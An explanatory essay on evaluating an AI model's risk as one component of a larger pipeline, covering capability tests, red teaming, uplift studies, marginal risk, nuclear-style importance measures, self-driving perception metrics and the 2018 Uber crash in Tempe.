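# Evaluating an AI model's risk when it is one part of a larger system

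## Models as parts of larger systems, and three ways to test them

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data to turn inputs into outputs, such as photographs into labels or questions into answers. Evaluating its risk means estimating how much harm it could do, or help people do. This is hard partly because a model is usually one part of a pipeline, a chain of steps done by software and people in which each step's output feeds the next. Harm appears at the end of the pipeline, and the evaluator has to work out how much of it to attribute to the model.

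Many pipelines have three steps. Sensing turns some part of the world into data, triage determines which cases deserve attention first, and planning sets what to do about them. In a forest service's wildfire watch, for example, cameras on towers photograph the hills and an image-recognition model marks anything that looks like smoke. A second model or a duty officer ranks the alerts, and a planner, perhaps with a language model's help, decides which crews go where. A model or a person can carry out any of these steps. Each part of the chain, whether a model, a camera, a database or a human reviewer, is a component.

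Suppose a model does the triage, and in a test on 1,000 past fires it wrongly dismisses 100. If the duty officer rechecks the dismissed alerts and catches 60 of those fires, the service misses 40. If the officer has come to trust the model and rechecks nothing, the service misses all 100. Now suppose that before the model arrived, officers sorted every alert by hand and missed 70. The model then makes the service safer if the officer rechecks its dismissals and more dangerous if the officer doesn't, even though its test score is the same. The difference comes from reliance, which is how far people act on a model's output without checking it. The officers missed 70 fires before the model arrived because their throughput, the number of cases a pipeline handles in a given time, was too low to keep up with the alerts.

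### The model, the agent and the deployed system

Writers on AI often use "model" and "system" for the same thing. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and its related terms and 43 of an AI model, many of them vague about the boundary between the two. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure of the calculation), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

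An agent is a kind of system in which software runs a model in a loop, carries out the actions the model requests using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and feeds the results back in for the next step. The deployed system is wider, consisting of the model and the software, data, people and procedures around it in actual use. The forest service's deployed system includes the duty officer and the rule about rechecking alerts.

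These boundaries can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an AI application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components outside the model had led it to produce the material.

The distinction between a model and a system is less clear in testing than the definitions suggest, because nobody can test a model's parameters alone. A tester of a language model has to write a prompt and choose a rule for picking words from the model's probabilities, and may add tools. The same model will do better at arithmetic with a calculator. So a published "model score" describes a small system, often one the developer has tuned to get a good result.

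### What each method holds fixed

A standalone capability test measures what a model can do by itself. The tester fixes the tasks, the scoring rule and the conditions, and changes only the model. The result is a score, such as the share of tasks done correctly or the 100 dismissed fires in 1,000. These tests are popular for practical reasons. In automated versions, the answers are graded by software, often another language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says that automated tests scale to large numbers of results and treat different models consistently. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators also use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. But a system's safety can also depend on people such as the duty officer, whom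 these tests leave out.

System-level red teaming reverses the arrangement. Testers take the whole deployed system as it stands, safeguards included, and vary their attacks on it. They might feed the forest service doctored photographs, or flood the triage step with false smoke until real alerts sink down the list. The result is a set of failures, often with a success rate: the share of attacks that worked. A failure found this way proves that the system can fail and usually shows how. The success rate is much harder to interpret. It depends on how skilled the testers were and which attacks they tried, so it does not give the frequency of failure in ordinary use. Nor does it isolate the model's part. If testers get in through a badly protected database, they might have broken the old system, with no model in it, just as easily. (Developers also call it red teaming when they attack a model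 by itself. For the question of what a model contributes to a pipeline, that exercise has the same blind spot as a standalone test.)

The third method measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Marginal risk is the risk with the model minus the risk without it (the baseline), all else equal. In an uplift study, researchers keep the task and time limit the same, assign people at random to work with or without the model, and compare the groups' results, such as success rates or hours spent. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, 15 of them randomised trials. The studies had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues see the controlled comparison as the advantage over red teaming,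 which often lacks the structure needed for a reliable causal estimate.

Organizations use "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects some of the conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute has used the word for help to people who want to do harm. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. That last use compares two models' standalone scores, with no person involved.

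### Why half of the comparison is missing

Marginal risk has a short formula:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{with model}) - R(\text{without model})$$

Here $R$ is the expected harm, for instance the share of fires that the service misses. In the invented example, the result is 0.04 − 0.07 = −0.03 if the officer rechecks and 0.10 − 0.07 = +0.03 if the officer does not. A negative value means that the model prevents more harm than it causes.

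The service cannot observe the second term. Once it runs the model, it can count the fires it misses, but not the fires it would have missed that same summer without the model. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland wrote $Y_t(u)$ for the outcome when a unit $u$ (a person, a machine, a fire season) receives a treatment, and $Y_c(u)$ for its outcome under the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. Nobody can observe both values for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

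There are two ways round it, and each needs assumptions that no one can fully test. One is to assume that the unit would have behaved as it did before. That may be reasonable for a piece of laboratory equipment, but it is a poor bet for a fire service, since last summer had different weather. The other gives up on the single unit and estimates an average. Some units get the treatment and others the control, and the difference between the group averages estimates

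$$T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$$

A randomised uplift study does exactly this.

The average still depends on what the control group gets. In Holland's account, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and a group without the model might still have a search engine, a human expert or an older AI tool. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Developers disagree about whether the baseline should include other AI models already on the market, which matters most when companies set safety thresholds.

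Both sides of the comparison can also change during a study. Members of the control group can open a chatbot on their own, far more easily than patients in a drug trial can get the drug. The provider may also update the model partway through. An expert on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse far more requests after an update, and that the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. The result with the model can also keep changing after release, which is partly why the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) considers monitoring after deployment necessary.

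For the worst harms, analysts cannot measure even an average, because nobody can stage a few hundred real attacks and count the casualties. They instead use a risk model, which breaks a harm into steps and gives each an estimated probability or size. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates a baseline for every step in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement. Analysts then calculate how much language models add to the risk. The estimate is only as good as the history behind it. There is no such history of people losing control of an AI, so the method has no baseline for that scenario.

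### From testing models to testing systems

The case against relying on standalone tests developed in 2023 and 2024. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what an AI system and its technical parts do, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. In the case of misinformation, a capability test can show how often a chatbot gets facts wrong. Whether readers believe the errors depends on who they are and how the application presents its answers, and whether public knowledge suffers depends on things like fact-checking institutions.

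Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the idea from safety engineering. Older industrial practice examined each part of a process for ways it could fail, then added up the results to judge the whole. This worked for plants where hazardous materials moved through constrained steps, but it works badly for software and people because they can interact in so many ways. The researchers therefore call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". Yet when they surveyed the available evaluations in October 2023, most tested capabilities.

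Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in a larger count, *Measuring What Matters*, which covered 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical qualities from 257 papers. Of these measures, 57.3% targeted the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% how users interact with the output (a measure could fall into more than one category). They finished collecting papers in February 2024, so their figures don't reflect any later changes in practice.

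Software engineers also objected that testing a model does not test the software that contains it. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, gave the example of a self-parking car. A good score for the object-recognition model does not make the car safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. Their taxonomy has two levels. At the component level, evaluators check the data, the model, the ordinary software and the guardrails (filters and limits that keep a system within bounds). At the system level, they check whether the assembled product works correctly and what risks it carries. For general-purpose AI, they also check how tools, guardrails and users change what it can do. Xia and colleagues called the integration of AI and non-AI components critical but left it outside their scope. Failures are "rarely isolated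 to the model", as a practitioner quoted in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) put it, so anyone evaluating a pipeline most needs a method for testing that integration.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the bluntest version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get at someone's accounts or data. A phishing email may tell the reader to open an attachment before a deadline, as ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model writing the email never receives. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences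 belong mostly outside the model, in email scanners for instance, and that evaluators should measure marginal risk.

They applied the same standard to an early OpenAI study of biological threats. The study compared language models with the internet as sources of information, which they thought was better than having no baseline. But making a weapon also requires a laboratory and materials. The study did not test whether AI helps anyone get those, so any uplift it found in getting information would not establish the marginal risk of the whole process.

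Narayanan and Kapoor limited their argument mainly to misuse and thought it weaker for accidents. They also accepted that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. The phishing example works only if the attacker keeps the email and the attachment apart. If one agent writes the email and builds the malicious file, the model does receive the incriminating part. Attackers can avoid this by splitting up the work, but that takes effort. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its context, and that blanket rules either way do not help. His position seems sounder, and it does not remove the need for a baseline.

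Developers still test models in isolation because they must decide whether to release a model before they know where people will use it. A standalone test needs no finished pipeline and no baseline, so developers can run it before they make that decision.

### Nine cases, nine questions

- Nuclear power plants: how much of a plant's risk depends on one component? Engineers answer with importance measures, numbers that say how much a system's risk changes when one component fails or becomes perfect.
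- Self-driving cars: which errors of perception change how the car drives?
- Medical triage: what happens to a model's accuracy when doctors or patients act on its output?
- Laboratory trials in biology: how much does AI help add to a novice's practical work?
- Cyberattacks: how do a model's effects on single steps add up over a whole attack?
- ARIA, a pilot evaluation by NIST: what do three kinds of test find when testers run them all on the same applications?
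- The strike on a school in Minab, Iran: how far is attribution possible, that is, deciding which components caused a given harm, and to what extent?
- Military planning agents: does composability hold, so that tests of the parts reveal how the whole will behave?
- Company thresholds and laws: how large must a model's contribution be before a developer has to act?

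## Nuclear power plants: calculating one component's share of the risk

Accidents that damage a reactor's core are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them, so they calculate it using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). PRA breaks an accident into smaller events, gives each a probability and combines these into a figure for the whole plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first large PRA study, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts PRA among five research traditions behind current attempts to quantify AI risk. PRA is attractive because engineers can change one component in the calculation and see how much the plant's risk changes.

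### Fault trees

The main tool is the fault tree. An analyst starts from the accident and works down to the events that could cause it. Nicoletti, Lopuhaa and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, describe the tree as a model of how component failures arise and spread until the whole system fails. The lowest level consists of basic events, such as "pump fails to start", which the analyst does not break down further. Logic gates join the events. An AND gate passes a failure up the tree only if every event below it happens, while an OR gate needs just one. If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate roughly adds them when the probabilities are small.

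Suppose a reactor loses its cooling if both of its pumps fail, or if the power supply they share fails. Each pump fails with probability 0.01 and the power supply with probability 0.001 (these figures are invented). If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the reactor loses cooling with a probability of about 0.0011. The power supply accounts for about nine-tenths of that risk, even though it is one-tenth as likely to fail as either pump.

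Event trees run in the other direction, starting from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branching at each safety system or operator action according to whether it works. Together the two kinds of tree give a core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year. This is the plant's R, the risk that the importance measures divide up.

### Four importance measures

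Write $R(1_i)$ for the system's risk when component $i$ has certainly failed, and $R(0_i)$ for the risk when it never fails. The Birnbaum measure is the distance between the two:

$$B_i = R(1_i) - R(0_i)$$

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which risk rises if the component fails, and risk reduction worth (RRW) is the factor by which it falls if the component becomes perfect:

$$RAW_i = \frac{R(1_i)}{R} \qquad RRW_i = \frac{R}{R(0_i)}$$

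The Fussell-Vesely measure (FV) is the fraction of today's risk that would disappear if the component became perfect:

$$FV_i = \frac{R - R(0_i)}{R} = 1 - \frac{1}{RRW_i}$$

This follows the NRC's glossary of risk terms. Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that the literature does not always define these measures consistently, so a reader comparing two studies has to check the formulas.

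RAW and FV can give very different impressions of a part's importance. In the cooling example, a broken pump raises the risk tenfold, but a perfect pump would lower it by only 9%, so operators have good reason to maintain the pump but little reason to improve it.

### Cut-offs for special care

American regulators traditionally sorted equipment into "safety-related" and everything else, and safety-related equipment had to meet requirements beyond normal industrial practice, known as special treatment. Since 2004, plant owners have been able to choose an alternative. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* also divides equipment by whether it performs a function significant to safety, which makes four classes. Owners may relax special treatment for safety-related parts that matter little to safety, though those parts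 must still work. Parts with significant functions get attention even if they were not classed as safety-related.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, wrote the procedure for deciding which parts matter, and the NRC accepted it for trial use in 2006. NEI's guideline makes a component a candidate for the "safety-significant" group if it exceeds any one of these values:

- an FV of 0.005, summed over all the ways the component can fail
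- a RAW of 2 for any single failure
- a RAW of 20 for a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components at once

The guideline's example is a valve with two sister valves. Its FV is 0.01082, which is over the limit, but its individual RAW is only 1.7 because the other valves can do its job. If a shared cause kept all three shut, the risk would be 54 times as high, so all three become candidates.

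Even when a component stays under every limit, analysts recalculate with all human error probabilities at the top of their plausible range, then at the bottom, and do the same for common-cause failures. A panel of people who know the plant makes the final classification, and the owner has to review the results at least once every two refuelling outages.

NEI took the cut-offs from values already accepted in similar applications. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, pointed out that other applications used quite different limits, such as an FV of 0.1 or a RAW of 100, and that nobody knew how the choice of limits affected the core damage frequency.

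### A better component and more harm

The same arithmetic works for a pipeline with AI in it. This example is invented. In the forest service's wildfire watch, let the harm be a needless evacuation. For that to happen, the detection model has to mistake fog for smoke (probability 0.02 per case), the triage step has to pass the false alarm on (0.10), and the duty officer has to approve an evacuation (0.30). Each of the last two figures is the chance of an error given that the false alarm has got that far. The tree is a single AND gate:

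$$R = 0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.0006$$

That is 0.6 expected needless evacuations in 1,000 cases. If triage passed on every false alarm, R would be 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, and if it passed on none, R would be zero. So triage has a Birnbaum measure of 0.006, a RAW of 10, an infinite RRW and an FV of 100%. The other two steps work out the same way:

| Step | Error probability | Birnbaum | RAW | RRW | FV |
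|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.02 | 0.030 | 50 | infinite | 100% |
| Triage | 0.10 | 0.006 | 10 | infinite | 100% |
| Approval | 0.30 | 0.002 | 3.3 | infinite | 100% |

The harm needs all three errors, so perfecting any one step would prevent all of it. Each step's FV share is therefore 100%, and the three shares correctly add up to 300%. FV measures how much fixing a step would help, but it cannot be used to divide the blame among the steps. Anyone who takes triage's 100% as proof that triage is the culprit must say the same of the officer, whose share is also 100%.

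Now the service installs a model that halves triage's errors, to 0.05. In a standalone capability test this is a plain improvement. But the officer sees that the alerts have become more trustworthy and starts to wave them through, approving 90% of the false ones. Triage is also faster, so the service connects more cameras and handles 10,000 cases in the time it used to take for 1,000:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.90 = 9$$

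The expected number of needless evacuations rises from 0.6 to 9. Better triage halves the number, greater reliance triples it, and higher throughput multiplies it by ten. The risk per case also rises by half, from 0.0006 to 0.0009. The model would have reduced the risk per case only if the officer's approval rate had stayed below 60%.

Throughput is harder to judge than reliance because nobody was watching those 9,000 extra cases before, and some will contain real fires. A fair assessment would weigh the fires caught against the needless evacuations, but this R includes only the evacuations.

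The importance measures also behave oddly here. Triage's RAW doubles to 20 because triage got better: in a chain like this one, a step's RAW is 1 divided by its own error probability, so the rarer its errors are, the more a complete failure would add. The officer's RAW drops from 3.3 to 1.1, which is under NEI's limit of 2. Someone who already approves nearly everything can hardly get worse, so RAW marks the officer as unimportant just when the officer's checking has collapsed. (FV is still 100%, so under NEI's rules the officer would remain a candidate for special care.)

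None of the four is a marginal risk either, because each compares a component with a perfect or broken version of itself, not with whatever it replaced. To find the marginal risk, an analyst has to calculate R once with the component and once with what it replaced, and estimate every step's probability again each time. Here the difference is 0.0009 − 0.0006 = +0.0003 per case.

### When the arithmetic holds

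A plant owner can look up how often a type of valve sticks, because the industry has run many such valves for years. A model's error rate is harder to establish because it depends on the inputs and may change with the next update. Jackson and colleagues add that classical PRA assumes engineers can list in advance the ways something can fail. This assumption fits language models poorly, because they work in open-ended settings and can produce errors that are hard to spot. They describe an adaptation, "PRA for AI", which replaces precise probabilities with broad bands of risk and requires assessors to write down their assumptions. This approach represents the evidence more honestly, but it is too imprecise for the evacuation example, where 0.0006 and 0.0009 could easily fall in the same band.

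The formulas also assume that one step can change while the others stay the same. When the RAW calculation sets triage's error to 1, it leaves the officer's approval rate at 0.30, though an officer facing ten times as many false alarms would surely behave differently. Better triage causes a similar problem even if the officer's trust never changes, because the false alarms that get past a good filter tend to be the convincing ones, and the officer will approve a larger share of them. Risk models of cyberattacks have to account for the same links between steps, and interactions among AI agents can be so strong that composability fails entirely.

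Analysts can include such dependence in the calculation if they know about it. A good way to start is to vary the human error rates, as nuclear analysts do. With the new triage model, raising the approval rate from 0.10 to 0.90 raises the expected harms in 10,000 cases from 1 to 9, which would show the service that it needs to monitor its officer. The difficulty is choosing the range, since one based on how officers behaved before the model arrived might not have included 0.90. Analysts should also account for common causes. If the officer checks alerts with an assistant built on the triage model, the officer and the model may well make the same mistakes, like three valves with the same defect.

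### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection. PRA analyzes failures, but some accidents happen while every component does what its designers intended. Her example in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted, and gas built up. An automatic protection system then closed the path to the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves and the reactor exploded, even though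 the protection system and the valves had worked as designed.

Leveson argues that software makes such accidents more likely because it seldom breaks and instead does what its developers wanted in situations where that is unsafe. She proposes treating safety as a problem of control. Analysts map who or what controls each process, what information the controller gets, and which actions would be dangerous in which circumstances. They still consider component failures, but as one cause among several.

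An earlier paper, *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004), described how systems drift into danger through a series of small adaptations, without anyone deciding to take the risk. The duty officer's growing reliance is this kind of drift. No component in the evacuation example breaks, and the model performs better than its predecessor.

PRA practitioners had conceded some of the method's limits long before Leveson's critique. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote in 2000 that importance measures usually cover single parts, while a group of individually minor parts can matter a great deal. It added that gaps in the underlying PRA, for instance on fires or human performance, distort every measure. It recommended treating the numbers as advice to the expert panel and making sure the panel knew the measures' weaknesses.

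This approach handles arbitrary cut-offs well, but it handles accidents like Moerdijk less well. A fault tree can include "catalyst reacts with ethylbenzene" as a basic event only if someone thinks of it, and a panel that shares the designers' beliefs will not. It is unclear how much better Leveson's method does, since Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. The two approaches seem complementary for AI pipelines. Analysts can map the controls to find that the officer's trust depends on the model's record, then calculate how much that dependence affects the risk.

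In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting plant owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change to a plant causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or in the likelihood of a malfunction. The agency has its own doubts about software, and it asked for views on whether this approach works for facilities with digital systems in *Executive Order 14300* (2026), its slides for a public meeting. It expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

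### Working back from the purpose

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend working from the system's risk down to its components, the reverse of the methods described so far. Once a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify the harms it might do and how large they are. From these they can derive how dependable the system must be, and so how much assurance, meaning justified confidence, they need in it. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "safe use of AI" with "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy. They would treat the model as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its outputs while it runs. If the checker also has to be an AI, they want it to differ from the model it checks.

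If the forest service can tolerate one needless evacuation in 10,000 cases, R must not exceed 0.0001. With an officer who approves 30% of false alarms, triage may pass on at most 1.7% of them. With an officer who approves 90%, the limit is 0.6%. The new model passes on 5%, which is too high with either officer, however well the model compares with the old triage step.

Bloomfield and Rushby go further and call the alignment of opaque models intractable. Their argument about purpose holds even if they are wrong about this, because a well-aligned model would still need a different error limit for each officer. But the argument requires knowing the model's purpose, and they acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify for a general-purpose language model that writes code one minute and letters the next. A developer who sells one triage model to forty fire services also has no single limit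 to meet, because each service has its own officers and tolerance for needless evacuations.

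## Self-driving cars: which errors of perception matter to the driving

The evacuation example gave each step a single error probability, but one number rarely describes sensing well because a detector (a model that finds objects in camera images or laser scans) makes many kinds of error, most of them harmless. In a typical self-driving car, the detector draws a box around each object and labels it, a tracker links the boxes from one moment to the next, and a planner chooses a path. A detection error affects safety only if it changes what the car does.

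### How testers score detectors

Testers compare the detector's boxes with boxes drawn by people. A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps a person's box enough or, on some benchmarks, if the centres are close. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Each box has a confidence score, and only boxes above a cut-off are counted. Lowering the cut-off finds more real objects but also adds false detections. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off changes. Testers calculate it for each class, such as cars or pedestrians, and usually report the mean across classes.

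This calculation does not depend on where the object is relative to the car. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane with missing a car 10 m straight ahead on a collision course. Both errors lower recall by the same amount. A missed pedestrian counts in a different class, but its effect on the score depends on how many pedestrians the test set contains, not on the danger. If the test set has equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, missing a distant parked car lowers the score about as much as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car.

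The nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, gives half its weight to average precision and half to the accuracy of the boxes' position, size, heading and other properties. The score does little to distinguish dangerous misses from harmless ones.

### Comparing the plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed using a planner to weigh the errors. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), takes four steps:

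1. Train a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the map and the objects around it. The network gives a probability for each 30 cm square of a grid.
2. Feed it the true objects in a scene and record the probabilities.
3. Feed it the detector's objects for the same scene and record them again.
4. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities diverge at each time step, and add up the results.

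$$PKL(A) = \sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*_{\le t})\;\|\;p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s_{\le t}))\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position a time $\Delta$ after the present, $o^*$ is the true objects, $A(s)$ is what detector $A$ finds in the sensor data, and $p_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

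It is zero when they are identical and large when $Q$ gives little probability to something likely under $P$.

Take an invented scene with a pedestrian ahead and a parked car far off, and look at one time step, with three possible distances for the car to have travelled:

| Objects given to the planner | Under 5 m | 5–15 m | Over 15 m | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the true scene) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
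| Parked car missing | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Pedestrian missing | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2.90 |

The last figure is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.02) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.08) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90). Each detector missed one object, but the second miss scores several thousand times worse.

To check the metric against human judgement, Philion and colleagues added artificial errors to 75 scenes, choosing cases where PKL and NDS differed on which set of errors was more dangerous. Online workers gave 730 responses, 79% of which agreed with PKL. This is decent evidence that PKL matches intuition, but some workers' comments suggested they had not understood the task, and nobody checked whether the errors would have caused crashes.

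PKL also measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change does. If the example is reversed, so that the road is empty and the detector reports a phantom pedestrian, the two distributions swap and PKL is 2.48. That is nearly as high as the score for missing a real pedestrian, though the result is a needless stop. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, make this objection with a traffic cone: a long detour around a phantom cone changes the plan much more than a slight swerve that hits a real one.

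Their alternative uses the planner's scores for its options to measure how much an error reduces the best plan's lead over the other plans. It can therefore register a near miss even when the car's path stays the same. Ten human drivers compared 258 pairs of real scenes and preferred this metric's ranking to PKL's, 61% to 39%.

### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car and counted its collisions on 36 routes. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) had 0.91. The best planner-centred measure, the average distance between plans made from the true objects and plans made from the detected ones, reached only 0.77. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision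 raised its correlation to 0.96.

This counts against planner-centred evaluation, though less than it seems to. Schreier and colleagues tested distances between plans, which have the weakness Li and Yang describe, and did not test PKL. They also used two snapshots of each of eight detector designs, one from halfway through training. A half-trained detector scores badly on nearly any measure and also makes the car drive badly, so the high correlations are little help in choosing between two good detectors. But the study does show that average precision is a reasonable and quick first filter. Scoring a detector took about four minutes, compared with three days to test it in the simulator.

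Later work is less favourable to average precision. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier study, which found correlations with simulated collisions of 0.70 for average precision and 0.81 for NDS. Their own metric reached 0.93. It needs no planner, and it penalises boxes that leave part of an object uncovered or place it farther away than it is. When they trained a complete driving system to avoid errors of this kind, its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the errors and measured the effect on collisions.

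Distance between paths is also a poor measure of whole driving models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between a model's average distance from a recorded path and its driving performance in simulation. A newer score from the NAVSIM benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.90 with that performance across eight models.

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, used the idea to run the detector. Their software inserts a hypothetical object at one location after another and checks whether the planner would act differently, much as an importance measure shows what would happen if a component failed. It then examines at high resolution only the locations where an object would change the planner's action, and the objects that led to the current decision. In about 98% of frames, this led to the same braking decision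 as examining the whole image at high resolution, with about a quarter of the pixels. In simulated driving, it also reduced needless hard braking from 3.97 to 3.07 occasions per run, apparently because examining everything closely had produced more false alarms.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

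The software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "unknown object" and "vehicle". It changed the label to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, and later went back to "unknown" once. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the next lane. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk.

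The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had built in because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. By then, the car could no longer avoid a crash within the software's braking limit. The software was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and it hit her at 39 mph.

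The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched them off in autonomous mode, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

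The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators contributed to the crash, and it traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, and rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

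### What a detector test could have caught

| Weakness | Would a detector test show it? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and changing labels | Yes, with the right scenes | Night scenes of people pushing bicycles |
| Discarded tracking history | No | Running the detector with the car's own tracker and planner |
| One-second delay, no braking to soften a crash | No | Simulated emergencies |
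| Factory braking switched off | No | Simulating the car with and without it |
| Distracted operator | No | Watching operators at work |
| Weak safety culture | No | Auditing the company |

Average precision would have counted the wrong labels in the first row, but it ignores their order. A detector that calls someone a bicycle for two seconds and then a pedestrian for two seconds can get the same score as one that switches between the labels throughout, though the switching was far worse for Uber's tracker.

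The original PKL would probably have missed the problem too. The planner that Philion and colleagues trained receives a map and the outlines of nearby objects over the previous two seconds, but not the objects' labels. If the outlines were in the right places, changing the labels would not have changed the score. The dangerous interaction was between Uber's detector and Uber's tracker, so a test with any other tracker could have missed it.

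The crash also shows why it is hard to say how much of a harm one component caused. The detector might well have prevented the crash if it had labelled the woman correctly throughout, because the software could use a consistently recognised pedestrian's movement to predict a crossing. But the factory brakes or an attentive operator might also have prevented it, so their shares of the harm add up to more than 100%, as with the three errors behind a needless evacuation.

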